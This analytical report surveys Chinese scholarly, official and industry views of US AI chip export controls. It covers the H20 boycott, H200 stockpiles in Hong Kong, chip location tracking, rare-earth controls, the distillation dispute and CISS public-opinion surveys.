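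Chinese scholars were accusing Washington of containment before Trump's second term. Qin Yubin and Jiang Tianjiao's *拜登政府对华技术地缘政治竞争* (2023), published in the SIIS journal, said Biden was building a "technology containment alliance". Liu Jin's *拜登政府对华科技战略的梯次化特点* (2024), published in CICIR's journal, called Biden's approach more deceptive and dangerous than Trump's first-term policy. These authors accuse Washington of hostility but don't generally recommend retaliation. Qin and Jiang wanted China to combine self-reliance with openness, and Cui wanted consultation between equals. Lu and Cai recommended joint research on AI risks, complementary civilian work and crisis management.

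Chinese scholars disagree more about whether containment can succeed. Zhu Feng and Ling Banghao of Nanjing University argued in *从特朗普 1.0 到特朗普 2.0* (2025) that Washington cannot sustain its policy for long because Americans are divided, allies have their own interests and the gap in national power has narrowed. Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan, was more cautious in a Guancha.cn interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Cai expected higher costs in the short term, then a push towards domestic substitutes, and a leap in capability only after a long process, if at all. Contrary to the popular idea that sanctions always make China stronger, Cai warned that pressure could make the gap permanent if Chinese companies merely duplicate one another's work.

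### Standards and markets

A related argument is that whoever writes the rules for AI will also sell most of it. In the interview, Cai Cuihong divided American policy into three stages. Trump's first administration tried to keep particular technologies from particular companies. Biden's targeted the inputs that limit how capable a model can become, such as memory chips and factory equipment. The second Trump administration wants the rest of the world to run on American AI. As evidence, Cai cites the July 2025 AI Action Plan, in which the administration promises to export the full American "stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to allies and partners.

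An earlier article, *美国对华科技竞争"战争化"策略* (Cai Cuihong and Wang Biye, 2025), named monopolising technology and setting standards as two goals at the core of American technology competition. Lu and Cai Yue extend the complaint to Europe. They write that the European Union wants to use its AI Act to lock in control of the global agenda, and that Britain uses safety testing, through its AI Safety Institute, to gain influence over technology.

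The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at Fudan, examines interviews that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave around the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Bessent proposed a protocol to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", and the research assistants noted that this wording moved the discussion away from what the two states might do to each other. He also said that the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". The research assistants saw this as an attempt to set global norms through what looked like a bilateral safety talk.

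They interpreted the terms for buying H200 chips in the same way. From Beijing's perspective, a Chinese company that accepted American testing and a payment to the US government would be helping Washington profit from China's computing infrastructure and recognising US authority over supply-chain rules. On this view, an approved sale can be as objectionable as a refused one, which may be one reason for Chinese reluctance to buy.

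The evidence on markets is strong because the American government announced the policy itself. The evidence that safety rules are a tool of dominance is weaker, consisting largely of Bessent's remark and a suspicion about European motives. That claim also fits poorly with Lu and Cai Yue's own account of an administration that scrapped Biden's safety order, since a government that hoped to hold its lead through safety rules would have had good reason to keep them.

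Cai Cuihong offers commercial advice, recommending that China build a community of developers around its open models, improve their licensing and earn foreign users' trust on data security. Cai also says China should offer to be one of several suppliers to France, Japan and other middle powers, so that they don't replace dependence on America with dependence on China.

### Shared risks

Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, is probably the most prolific advocate of working with Washington despite the controls. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, begins by conceding the containment argument: China "widely perceives" an exclusive American-led system and believes that the talk of security hides a wish to hold China back. Xiao writes that Western governments often expect trust to grow out of rules and inspections, whereas Chinese diplomats tend to see it as a condition for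 having them. On the Chinese view, cooperation on AI would have to wait indefinitely, but Xiao argues that it can't, because a system that escapes control could harm both countries whether or not they trust each other. Xiao therefore recommends that the two governments exchange information about accidents and keep crisis channels open, with the modest aim of reducing miscalculation.

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) develops the case in the CISS report of June 2026. Xiao adds that a government may mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, wants China and the United States to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" and lists loss of control, biological misuse and deepfakes among the problems they share. To show that Washington can cooperate, Sun cites the official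 AI talks of May 2024, Xi and Biden's agreement that November to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and a promise of cooperation after Xi met Trump in Busan in 2025. These events suggested that both American parties saw the need for contact.

Other scholars came to be concerned about these dangers in a different way. The *China x AI Reference list* includes a 2019 interview with Zeng Yi, a leading Chinese AI ethicist, whose translated title calls alignment with human values AI's biggest challenge. The interview took place three years before the chip controls, so it cannot have been a reply to them. Xue Lan, who chairs the science ministry's AI ethics committee, co-wrote a 2023 paper on extreme risks with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known Western researchers to warn of such dangers. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer,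 Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes experts of this kind as the builders of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the Western institutes.

*Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), which Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance wrote before the summit, presented AI risk as an issue that might rise above geopolitical conflict. They called for a regular channel for discussing risk and thought that even having one would be symbolically valuable. They also sorted American opinion into hawks who want pressure alongside any talks, moderates who want to manage specific dangers, and realists who think the current calm is just a pause in which each side builds its strength. Even Chinese authors who elsewhere write about "the US" as a single actor are evidently aware that Americans disagree about this.

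Ten days after the summit ended, however, the centre's research assistants called chips the most consequential and easily verified test of each side's sincerity in the AI talks. That would make a safety agreement depend on the dispute that the two governments are least likely to settle. Chinese advocates of dialogue differ on this point, and Xiao asks for much less. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao's article for the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, suggested that the governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Less than three months later, and three days before the two presidents met, Washington filed its rule on remote access.

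Xiao's article also criticises Beijing, which is unusual in this literature. Xiao wrote that China had called for serious technical talks but had not published a clear agenda or specific objectives, and so had left the United States to shape the discussion. Xiao proposed starting with misuse by non-state actors, where the two states' interests overlap most. CISS had already published a report on this topic in March 2026, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, after talks in Munich with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. The topic, which Bessent also chose, is appealing because it doesn't require either government to restrain itself.

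Chinese analysts can find the same American documents reassuring or threatening. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and a memorandum on AI and national security. Xiao counted them as encouraging signs that both governments now took AI safety seriously. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) stresses that Trump used the memorandum to tell the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one a writer chooses depends on the danger they have in mind.

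### Strategic stability

Some specialists think the main danger is AI's effect on the military balance, and that neither chip rules nor model testing will resolve it. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, published in the SIIS journal, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) blame the United States for letting AI spread from conventional into nuclear forces to preserve American dominance. They argue that military AI makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike and escalation more likely in a crisis, and that in peacetime it encourages an arms race and makes each side's forces harder to observe. They recommend that China strengthen its own AI-enabled forces while promoting global rules and looking for common ground with Washington. Strengthening those forces could easily produce the arms race that Ding and Jiang warn about.

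Qi Haotian of Peking University is more even-handed. In the CISS report, Qi explains how AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence. Better sensors and software might let the stronger country find the other's missiles, which would tempt it to strike. The weaker country, afraid of losing its weapons, would then have a reason to use them first. Qi thinks both countries could "win the race but lose security", but hesitates to call this a security dilemma because the term usually describes states that only want to keep what they have. In Qi's view, both countries want AI to change the balance in their favour. If so, assurances about intentions would not be enough by themselves, because each side's fears would be partly justified.

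Qi proposes a narrow remedy in which the two governments would set up a channel to establish whether a dangerous AI anomaly is real, local, disguised or still spreading, and would not use it to assign blame. Each would send a short standard message giving the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident it is about the cause, any signs of disguise and the containment steps taken. In his part of the report, Sun calls for Britain, France and Russia to join the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, but considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

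Dong Ting, another CISS fellow, applies similar thinking to fake videos. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy took nearly twelve hours to decode, and in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline. Dong writes that the hotline settled none of their disputes but gave leaders a few hours in which they did not have to react. Dong wants leaders to have the same pause when an AI-generated video seems to show one government attacking the other.

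In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University object to this habit of borrowing from the nuclear age and identify two mistakes. The first is to assume that AI resembles nuclear technology because both are disruptive, although they differ in their properties and in how they cause harm. The second is to treat the United States and China as a new pair of Cold War superpowers and ignore everyone else. Their criticism is strongest against plans to copy nuclear institutions wholesale and weaker against Dong's proposal, which borrows only the idea of buying time.

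In *超越二元论* (2025), an article in a Peking University journal, Qi also tries to get beyond a simple choice between competition and cooperation. The article classifies AI relations by how high a risk is and how easily people can identify it, which gives four types: regulatory control, joint development, adversarial racing and cautious separation. States that rate the same risk differently will also differ in how much they want to cooperate. This could explain the chip dispute without assuming bad faith, since Washington may see a high military risk where Beijing sees ordinary commerce.

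### Chinese and English versions

The CISS report exists in both languages, and the versions for foreign and Chinese readers mostly match, though a few passages differ.

| Author and subject | English version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao on AI governance and rivalry | There is a "growing risk" that rivalry absorbs it entirely | Rivalry is already drawing it in completely (正在被全面卷入) |
| Sun on the nuclear pledge | Make a bilateral understanding multilateral | Make it a more inclusive and binding (约束力) multilateral rule |
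| Sun on widening the pledge | Include other strategic systems with high deterrence potential | Try to include highly destructive conventional strategic weapons (常规战略武器) |
| Qi on military competition | It is not "simply" a security dilemma | It is not a security dilemma (并非"安全困境"), and its effects may be worse |

Sun's changes matter most because the English is vague on "binding" rules and a named class of conventional weapons, the parts that an American official would be most likely to reject. China-US Focus, an English-language site, published Xiao's and Sun's chapters on 11 May 2026, before the report appeared, so the English is not necessarily a softened translation of a Chinese original.

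CISS published a Chinese translation of the *Foreign Policy* article on its website. The translation keeps the criticism of Beijing, so Xiao was not saying it only to please Americans. It drops "by nonstate actors" from the heading of the first area for cooperation, leaving only "misuse" (滥用), which could include misuse by a government. It also adds that the foreign ministry had used similar language about risk, and it translates Xiao's "safety and security" simply as *anquan*.

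Tone seems to depend more on where a piece is published than on its language. In the Tongji article, written for a Chinese journal, Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue attribute American policy to an ambition for "unipolar hegemony" (单极霸权). Eight months later, in the CISS report, Lu wrote that America and China were taking different routes to artificial general intelligence (AI able to learn and reason across many fields). America concentrates on the most powerful models and China on spreading AI through the economy, and Lu considered both rational choices with their own weaknesses. The Chinese version of that chapter is as mild as the English. Lu may have changed tone because the report was connected with the Brookings talks, or because the two presidents had just agreed to reopen official talks. Zhao Minghao of Fudan also varies in tone. In the title of a 2023 Chinese-language article, which Lu and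 Cai cite, Zhao accuses America of containing and suppressing China through chips (芯片遏压). *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition* (Zhao, 2026) instead recommends "gradual, pragmatic, and modular" dialogue. Foreign readers who knew only the later work of either scholar would miss how strongly both had accused Washington of containment.

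## Technical commentary and decisions on chips

Chinese engineers and company heads can describe the effects of the chip controls more precisely than diplomats or scholars, because they have to find the chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because weaker model design and training methods doubled the requirement and less efficient use of data doubled it again. Liang was criticising Chinese engineering, but a developer who needs four times the computing power also suffers more from a limit on chips.

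Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to research on the next generation of models. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% at most.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026) gives a similar account from the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Practitioners there said that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and one called them "less than H100", referring to the chip Nvidia launched in 2022. Chinese companies still trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, which they accessed through partners abroad. Engineers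 also had to spend time adapting models to domestic chips, because most AI software is written for Nvidia's programming tools.

Several developers at the conference argued that the controls make AI more dangerous. They said that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power, since a laboratory short of chips is more likely to test less thoroughly. The incentive they describe is real, but Graylin also found that most of these laboratories treat safety as compliance with government rules. Such a laboratory might well use any extra chips for a bigger model.

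### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told People's Daily that there was no need to worry about chips. The interview ran on the front page on 10 June 2025, while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in London. Ren conceded that a single Huawei chip was a generation behind the American equivalent and said that Americans exaggerated Huawei's achievements, but he said the company could compensate with mathematics and by linking many chips together. He put Huawei's research budget at 180 billion yuan a year, about a third of it for basic research.

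The Atlas 950, which Huawei exhibited at the 2026 conference, takes this approach. It links up to 8,192 chips with fast connections and shared memory so they work more like one large computer. This helps with training, in which many chips work on one job. It does much less to cut the cost of inference, because each answer still takes as much work on the same inefficient chips. Graylin and colleagues report that Zhipu, a Beijing developer, has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei hardware. They expect companies with dependable access to Nvidia chips to keep using those chips for their main training runs, at least until the Atlas 950 proves reliable.

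Ren says Huawei can manage without American chips, but that doesn't mean the controls helped it do so. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Charles Sun, 2026) describes how they could have. Sun argues that when controls cut the supply of foreign chips, Chinese companies turn to domestic ones, which local governments subsidise. They redesign their models and working methods around those chips, which makes switching back expensive. Chinese chipmakers gain customers they could not have won from Nvidia in open competition, and the state gains influence over companies that depend on its subsidies. Sun adds that domestic chips must be good enough to train competitive models, or dependence on them will only produce failure.

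It's hard to say how much of China's progress the controls caused. Beijing had been subsidising chipmakers for years before October 2022, and American sanctions on the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei from 2018 had already convinced Xi that China could not rely on buying core technology. The available figures are also mixed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the controls cut its share of China's market for data-centre AI chips from near monopoly to effectively nothing, which is a huge opening for Chinese suppliers. But congressional projections cited by Graylin and colleagues put a Chinese equivalent of Nvidia's H200 in 2028, about four years after the H200 went on sale. Chinese contacts told them that a usable domestic version of the most advanced lithography machine was about five years away.

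The controls probably hurt Chinese AI developers now and help Chinese chip designers, though separate controls on factory equipment hurt the designers too. The speakers' interests differ in the same way, since Liang needs to buy good chips and Ren wants to sell his own.

### The H20, from ban to boycott

The H20 was the first chip that Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying even though Washington allowed its sale. In April 2025 a US licence requirement stopped sales, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. On 14 July Nvidia announced that Washington had promised to grant licences. The next day Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

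On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" (漏洞后门) in the H20 chip and submit evidence. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that its owner doesn't control. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It offered no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20 itself.

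Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state television, wrote on 10 August that the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe, and that customers could choose not to buy it. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the chip, particularly for government work. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting. In September it reported that the regulator had told large companies to stop buying the RTX 6000D, another Nvidia product for China. Washington had approved the H20 by then, but Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October.

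Chinese companies had been buying the H20 since early 2024 without any public objection from the regulator. If the chip contained a backdoor, it presumably contained one then too. By the time of the summons, however, members of Congress had introduced a tracking bill in May 2025, Lutnick had spoken openly of dependence, and Huawei had more chips to sell. The summons therefore makes more sense as a response to what Washington might demand of future chips than as the result of an inspection.

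### How location verification works

The sponsors of the Chip Security Act, the bill that worried the regulator, want to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the checks the bill would accept are inspections of data centres, written assurances from companies, and "pings" that make a chip signal its location.

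A ping shows how far away a chip could be at most by timing its reply. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a key that only it holds and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore and could not pass for one in a Singapore data centre.

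The method is better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at proving that it isn't. A congested network can delay a reply from a chip that is in the right place, and a disconnected chip sends no reply. A smuggler who extracted the secret key could also answer from a different machine. The American chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements.

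Chinese commentators make two objections to location checks on American chips, and the first is better supported. They say the checks are surveillance, which is true. If Washington could see the location of every American chip in China, it would have a good picture of where the country's AI data centres are. They also say the same technology would give Washington a remote off-switch. A location check doesn't do this, because the chip only has to reply to a signal. For a remote off-switch, the manufacturer would have to design the chip to shut down on an outside command or to start only with a valid licence.

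American politicians had given the Chinese regulator reason to suspect that they wanted a way to disable some chips. Foster told Reuters in May 2025 that he hoped eventually to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, as introduced that month, also called for a study of ways to modify the functioning of illegally acquired chips. Neither is evidence that the H20 has an off-switch.

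Nvidia replied on the day of the summons that its chips had no backdoors giving anyone remote access or control. Its security chief, David Reber, later rejected off-switches altogether in a blog post, arguing that hackers would eventually find and use them. He compared the proposal to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s with built-in government access. Researchers soon found flaws in that chip. Reber's argument suited Nvidia commercially, but many security engineers share it.

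Nvidia later moved closer to what the bill's sponsors wanted. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), the company announced software in December 2025 called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for newer cloud companies outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server data and signal delays, and covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Huang presented the software as a tool against smuggling in his written submission to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026).

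*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate and House leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, together with an 18-month ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Senator Elizabeth Warren summarised the position as "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". A Chinese commentator who warned of surveillance in August 2025 could fairly claim to have been right about the direction of American policy, though nobody has yet produced evidence of the alleged off-switch.

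### The H200 and the warehouses in Hong Kong

Washington's offer of the much stronger H200 in 2026 further tested Beijing's attitude, because Chinese developers badly wanted the chip. American officials approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries as still negligible in July.

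The first Nvidia H200 chips reached China in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the Chinese government approved imports case by case, and that most of each company's allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious place to put them but lacked the electricity to run them, as Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

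By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference. On the unofficial mainland market, the price of a server with eight H200s tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan.

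Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October but had no current plans to send more. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason. Sales of that size are too large to fit a Chinese boycott, but they are hard to reconcile with the estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips. Spread over that many chips, $2.4 billion would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia counted most of the chips in other quarters, or it had not yet counted them as sales, or the stockpile estimate is too high.

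### Why Beijing held the chips back

Observers have offered four explanations for Beijing's reluctance: distrust of American hardware, support for Chinese chipmakers, bargaining, and poor terms. Comparing several products helps distinguish these explanations.

| Product | American rule | Beijing's position | What Chinese companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, late 2025 | Licensed sales | Discouraged purchases | Bought about $50 million worth in a quarter |
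| RTX 6000D, 2025 | No licence needed | Reportedly told large companies to stop | Mostly avoided it as overpriced |
| H200, 2026 | Case-by-case licences | Small quantities, for training | Took what they could get, some of it through intermediaries |
| RTX PRO 5500, October 2026 | No licence needed | Unclear | Ordered more than six million |
| Blackwell chips rented abroad, 2026 | No licence needed to rent before the November rule | Apparently tolerated | Trained leading models on them |

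The orders for the RTX PRO 5500 are the best evidence of what the companies want. Although this workstation graphics card is far weaker than an H200, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia expected to make no more than three million for the whole world in 2027 and told partners they might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they asked for. Buyers who expect rationing often inflate their orders, so these probably exceed what the companies need, but companies that seriously feared a backdoor would not be competing for these cards.

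*中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026) reports that Chinese companies shunned the RTX 6000D because it cost too much for what it could do, but rushed to order the RTX PRO 5500, which performs about as well, once the shortage of computing power got worse. Poor terms may therefore explain some of the weak demand for Nvidia's cut-down products in 2025. That explanation doesn't fit the H200 in 2026, because companies were paying intermediaries three times the previous year's price despite unattractive terms that included American laboratory tests and a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the United States.

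The Chinese government may distrust the hardware more than Chinese companies do. Restricting H200s to training would be consistent with a fear of remote shutdown, because losing the chips during training would delay a project but losing them during inference would take a public service offline. But the policy could also be meant to support Huawei, since domestic chips are more competitive in inference. Beijing also evidently let companies train leading Chinese models on rented chips abroad, where Washington could cut off access without any hidden switch. The November 2026 rule on remote access was meant to do roughly that.

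Bargaining probably played some part in Beijing's refusals. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, and Beijing was offered the H200 only months after it turned away the H20. Yet Beijing also refused bulk imports of the H200, the better chip. In July 2026 the Chinese contacts of Graylin and colleagues asked most often for Washington to remove companies from its restriction lists. They also asked for access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Easier terms for the H200 were not among their main requests.

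Industrial policy is the explanation that best fits the evidence. Charles Sun found that a development zone in Beijing refunds 40 per cent of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30 per cent if it doesn't, while Hangzhou's rates are 30 and 20 per cent. In late 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese chips. The limits on the H200 extend this policy by letting developers buy some of the chips they need for training and reserving the rest of the market for domestic suppliers.

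The distrust behind the industrial policy is more general, and much closer to a fear of dependence than to the regulator's accusation about backdoors in the H20. American rules on the H20 changed twice in four months, and Nvidia's H200 shipments stopped without explanation. The AI Safety Governance Framework lists interrupted supply and backdoors as separate risks, which suggests that officials can worry about the first without believing in the second.

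### Rare earths as a response in kind

China has also used its own position in the supply chain. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, motors, weapons and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets made with them. Carmakers in several countries soon ran short.

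China drew more directly on American chip policy in the controls it announced on 9 October 2025. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Washington had similarly restricted foreign-made chips for Huawei. Beijing also announced case-by-case review of rare earths for AI research with potential military uses and for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, a threshold close to the one in the American rules of October 2022.

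Beijing suspended the October rules for a year after Xi and Trump met in Busan at the end of that month, and Washington suspended its 50 per cent ownership rule. The exchange gave Chinese officials a reason to think that imposing their own controls works better than complaining. China's controls have also encouraged governments abroad to support domestic producers, as American chip controls have in China. In July 2025, the US Defense Department bought a stake in the American rare-earth miner MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price, much as Chinese cities now subsidise domestic chips.

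### The distillation dispute

American companies also accuse Chinese laboratories of making up for scarce chips by distilling American models. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker model to imitate the answers. The developer never sees the strong model's weights but can acquire some of its abilities with much less computing power. Developers routinely distil their own models, but American companies' terms of service forbid competitors from distilling theirs.

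OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek gave its most detailed technical reply in material accompanying an article about its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025. It said it had not deliberately included text from OpenAI's models in the final stage of training the model on which it built R1. It acknowledged that the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek attributed R1's reasoning skill to reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and a program rewards the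 correct ones.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the article, said nobody could be certain that DeepSeek had not trained R1 on OpenAI's answers. He thought DeepSeek probably hadn't needed them, though, because other laboratories had got good results with its method. Those results are fairly good evidence about how R1 learned to reason, but they have no bearing on Anthropic's accusation, which came after the article and concerns account records. Such records would be more useful than either side's description of its training, but outsiders can't inspect them.

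DeepSeek is open about distillation. It used about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1, to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, and its licence lets anyone train on R1's outputs. Charles Sun considers distilling American models a rational response to Chinese subsidies that reward capability however a company acquires it. Sun also leaves open the simpler explanation that anyone can buy access to the models.

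China may soon have similar secrets to protect. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports that in July 2026 Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models and had discussed limiting foreign access to the best ones. The heads of Chinese laboratories said they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing their models' weights.

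## Surveys and systematic studies of Chinese texts

Quotations from prominent people such as Liang Wenfeng or Xiao Qian don't show how many others in China share their views. Surveys and counts of published texts can help estimate this, but the available ones cover American intentions in general and rarely chip controls.

### Where the "90 per cent" figure comes from

In *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2024), an annual survey by CISS, the Tsinghua University centre where Xiao works, 87.6% of respondents agreed that the United States was trying to contain China. Only somewhat more than 40% agreed that it wanted to trigger "peaceful evolution", the Communist Party's term for a Western effort to end its rule without war. Mankikar (2025), in *China's Pushback Against the U.S.*, a brief for an Indian think tank, wrongly reports that around 90% of the survey's respondents believed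 both.

CISS asked, in the wording of the Chinese edition, 以下关于美国对华战略的论述，您同意哪些？ ("Which of the following statements about US strategy towards China do you agree with?"). Respondents could tick any number of five statements. Two were the statements on containment (遏制) and peaceful evolution. The other three were that the United States does not want war or military conflict with China (ticked by more than 40%), that it hopes for healthy competition (8.2%), and that it hopes to cooperate for shared prosperity (6.4%). At least 28% of all respondents must have ticked both the statement about war and the one on containment, so many thought Washington wanted to hold China back without fighting it.

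CISS has published three rounds of its survey. The 2023 report covers a survey conducted a month after the first broad chip controls. CISS released the most recent report, for 2025, on 31 December 2025, and a 2026 round does not seem to be out yet.

| Round | Dates of survey | Valid responses | Question about the US | Main answers | Favourability of the US (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | November 2022 | 2,661 | Main reason for China–US tension | US factors only, 36%; conflicting interests, 34.5% | 2.19 |
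| 2024 | April 2024 | 2,662 | Which statements on US strategy do you agree with? | Trying to contain China's development, 87.6% | 1.85 |
| 2025 | July and September 2025 | 2,000 | Similar | Trying to contain China's development and rise, 78.8% | 2.38 |

The biggest problem with the 2024 question is that none of its five statements is Washington's own explanation, that it restricts a few technologies because of their military uses. A respondent who believed this had no good option and might well have chosen containment as the nearest one. The question also doesn't mention AI or chips. The 87.6% is therefore good evidence of general distrust, but poor evidence that Chinese people have considered and rejected the American case for chip controls.

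Respondents also knew which answer was politically safe. Mankikar quotes Xi Jinping as saying in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "comprehensive containment, encirclement and suppression". Anyone who chose containment a year later was agreeing with the country's leader. In the 2022 survey, 38.6% named central state media as their main source of news on international security, so many may sincerely believe what they read there. The survey can't distinguish sincere agreement from caution. But respondents did not repeat the official line on everything. In 2024, 55.6% told CISS that China gave too much foreign aid.

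The drop from 87.6% to 78.8% in 2025 suggests that attitudes toward the United States softened, and other answers support this. The share who thought relations had improved over the past year rose from 8% to 28%. But CISS had also added "and rise" to the containment statement and restored neutral and "don't know" options to some questions. In an experiment within the survey, some respondents read a news report about China–US trade before answering questions about the United States. Those who read a negative report rated the country 35 out of 100, those who read nothing rated it 41, and those who read a positive or neutral report rated it 48 and 50 respectively. CISS gives a single containment figure for all respondents, many of whom had apparently just read one of these reports. Because ratings differed by up to 15 points depending on the report, the nine-point drop between years is weak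 evidence that attitudes changed.

### Who answered, and what else worried them

CISS recruited respondents online and filled quotas for sex, age, region and urban or rural residence. It set no quota for education, and in 2024 about 85% of the sample had been to college or university, a far higher share than among Chinese adults generally. Only 7% were over 60. CISS gave a margin of error of 2.5 points for the first round, which covers chance variation but not differences between people who fill in online surveys and people who don't.

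Because of these flaws, the surveys may understate suspicion of the United States. In the 2022 survey, older and less educated people were the most likely to blame the tension on the United States alone, and the samples have too few of both.

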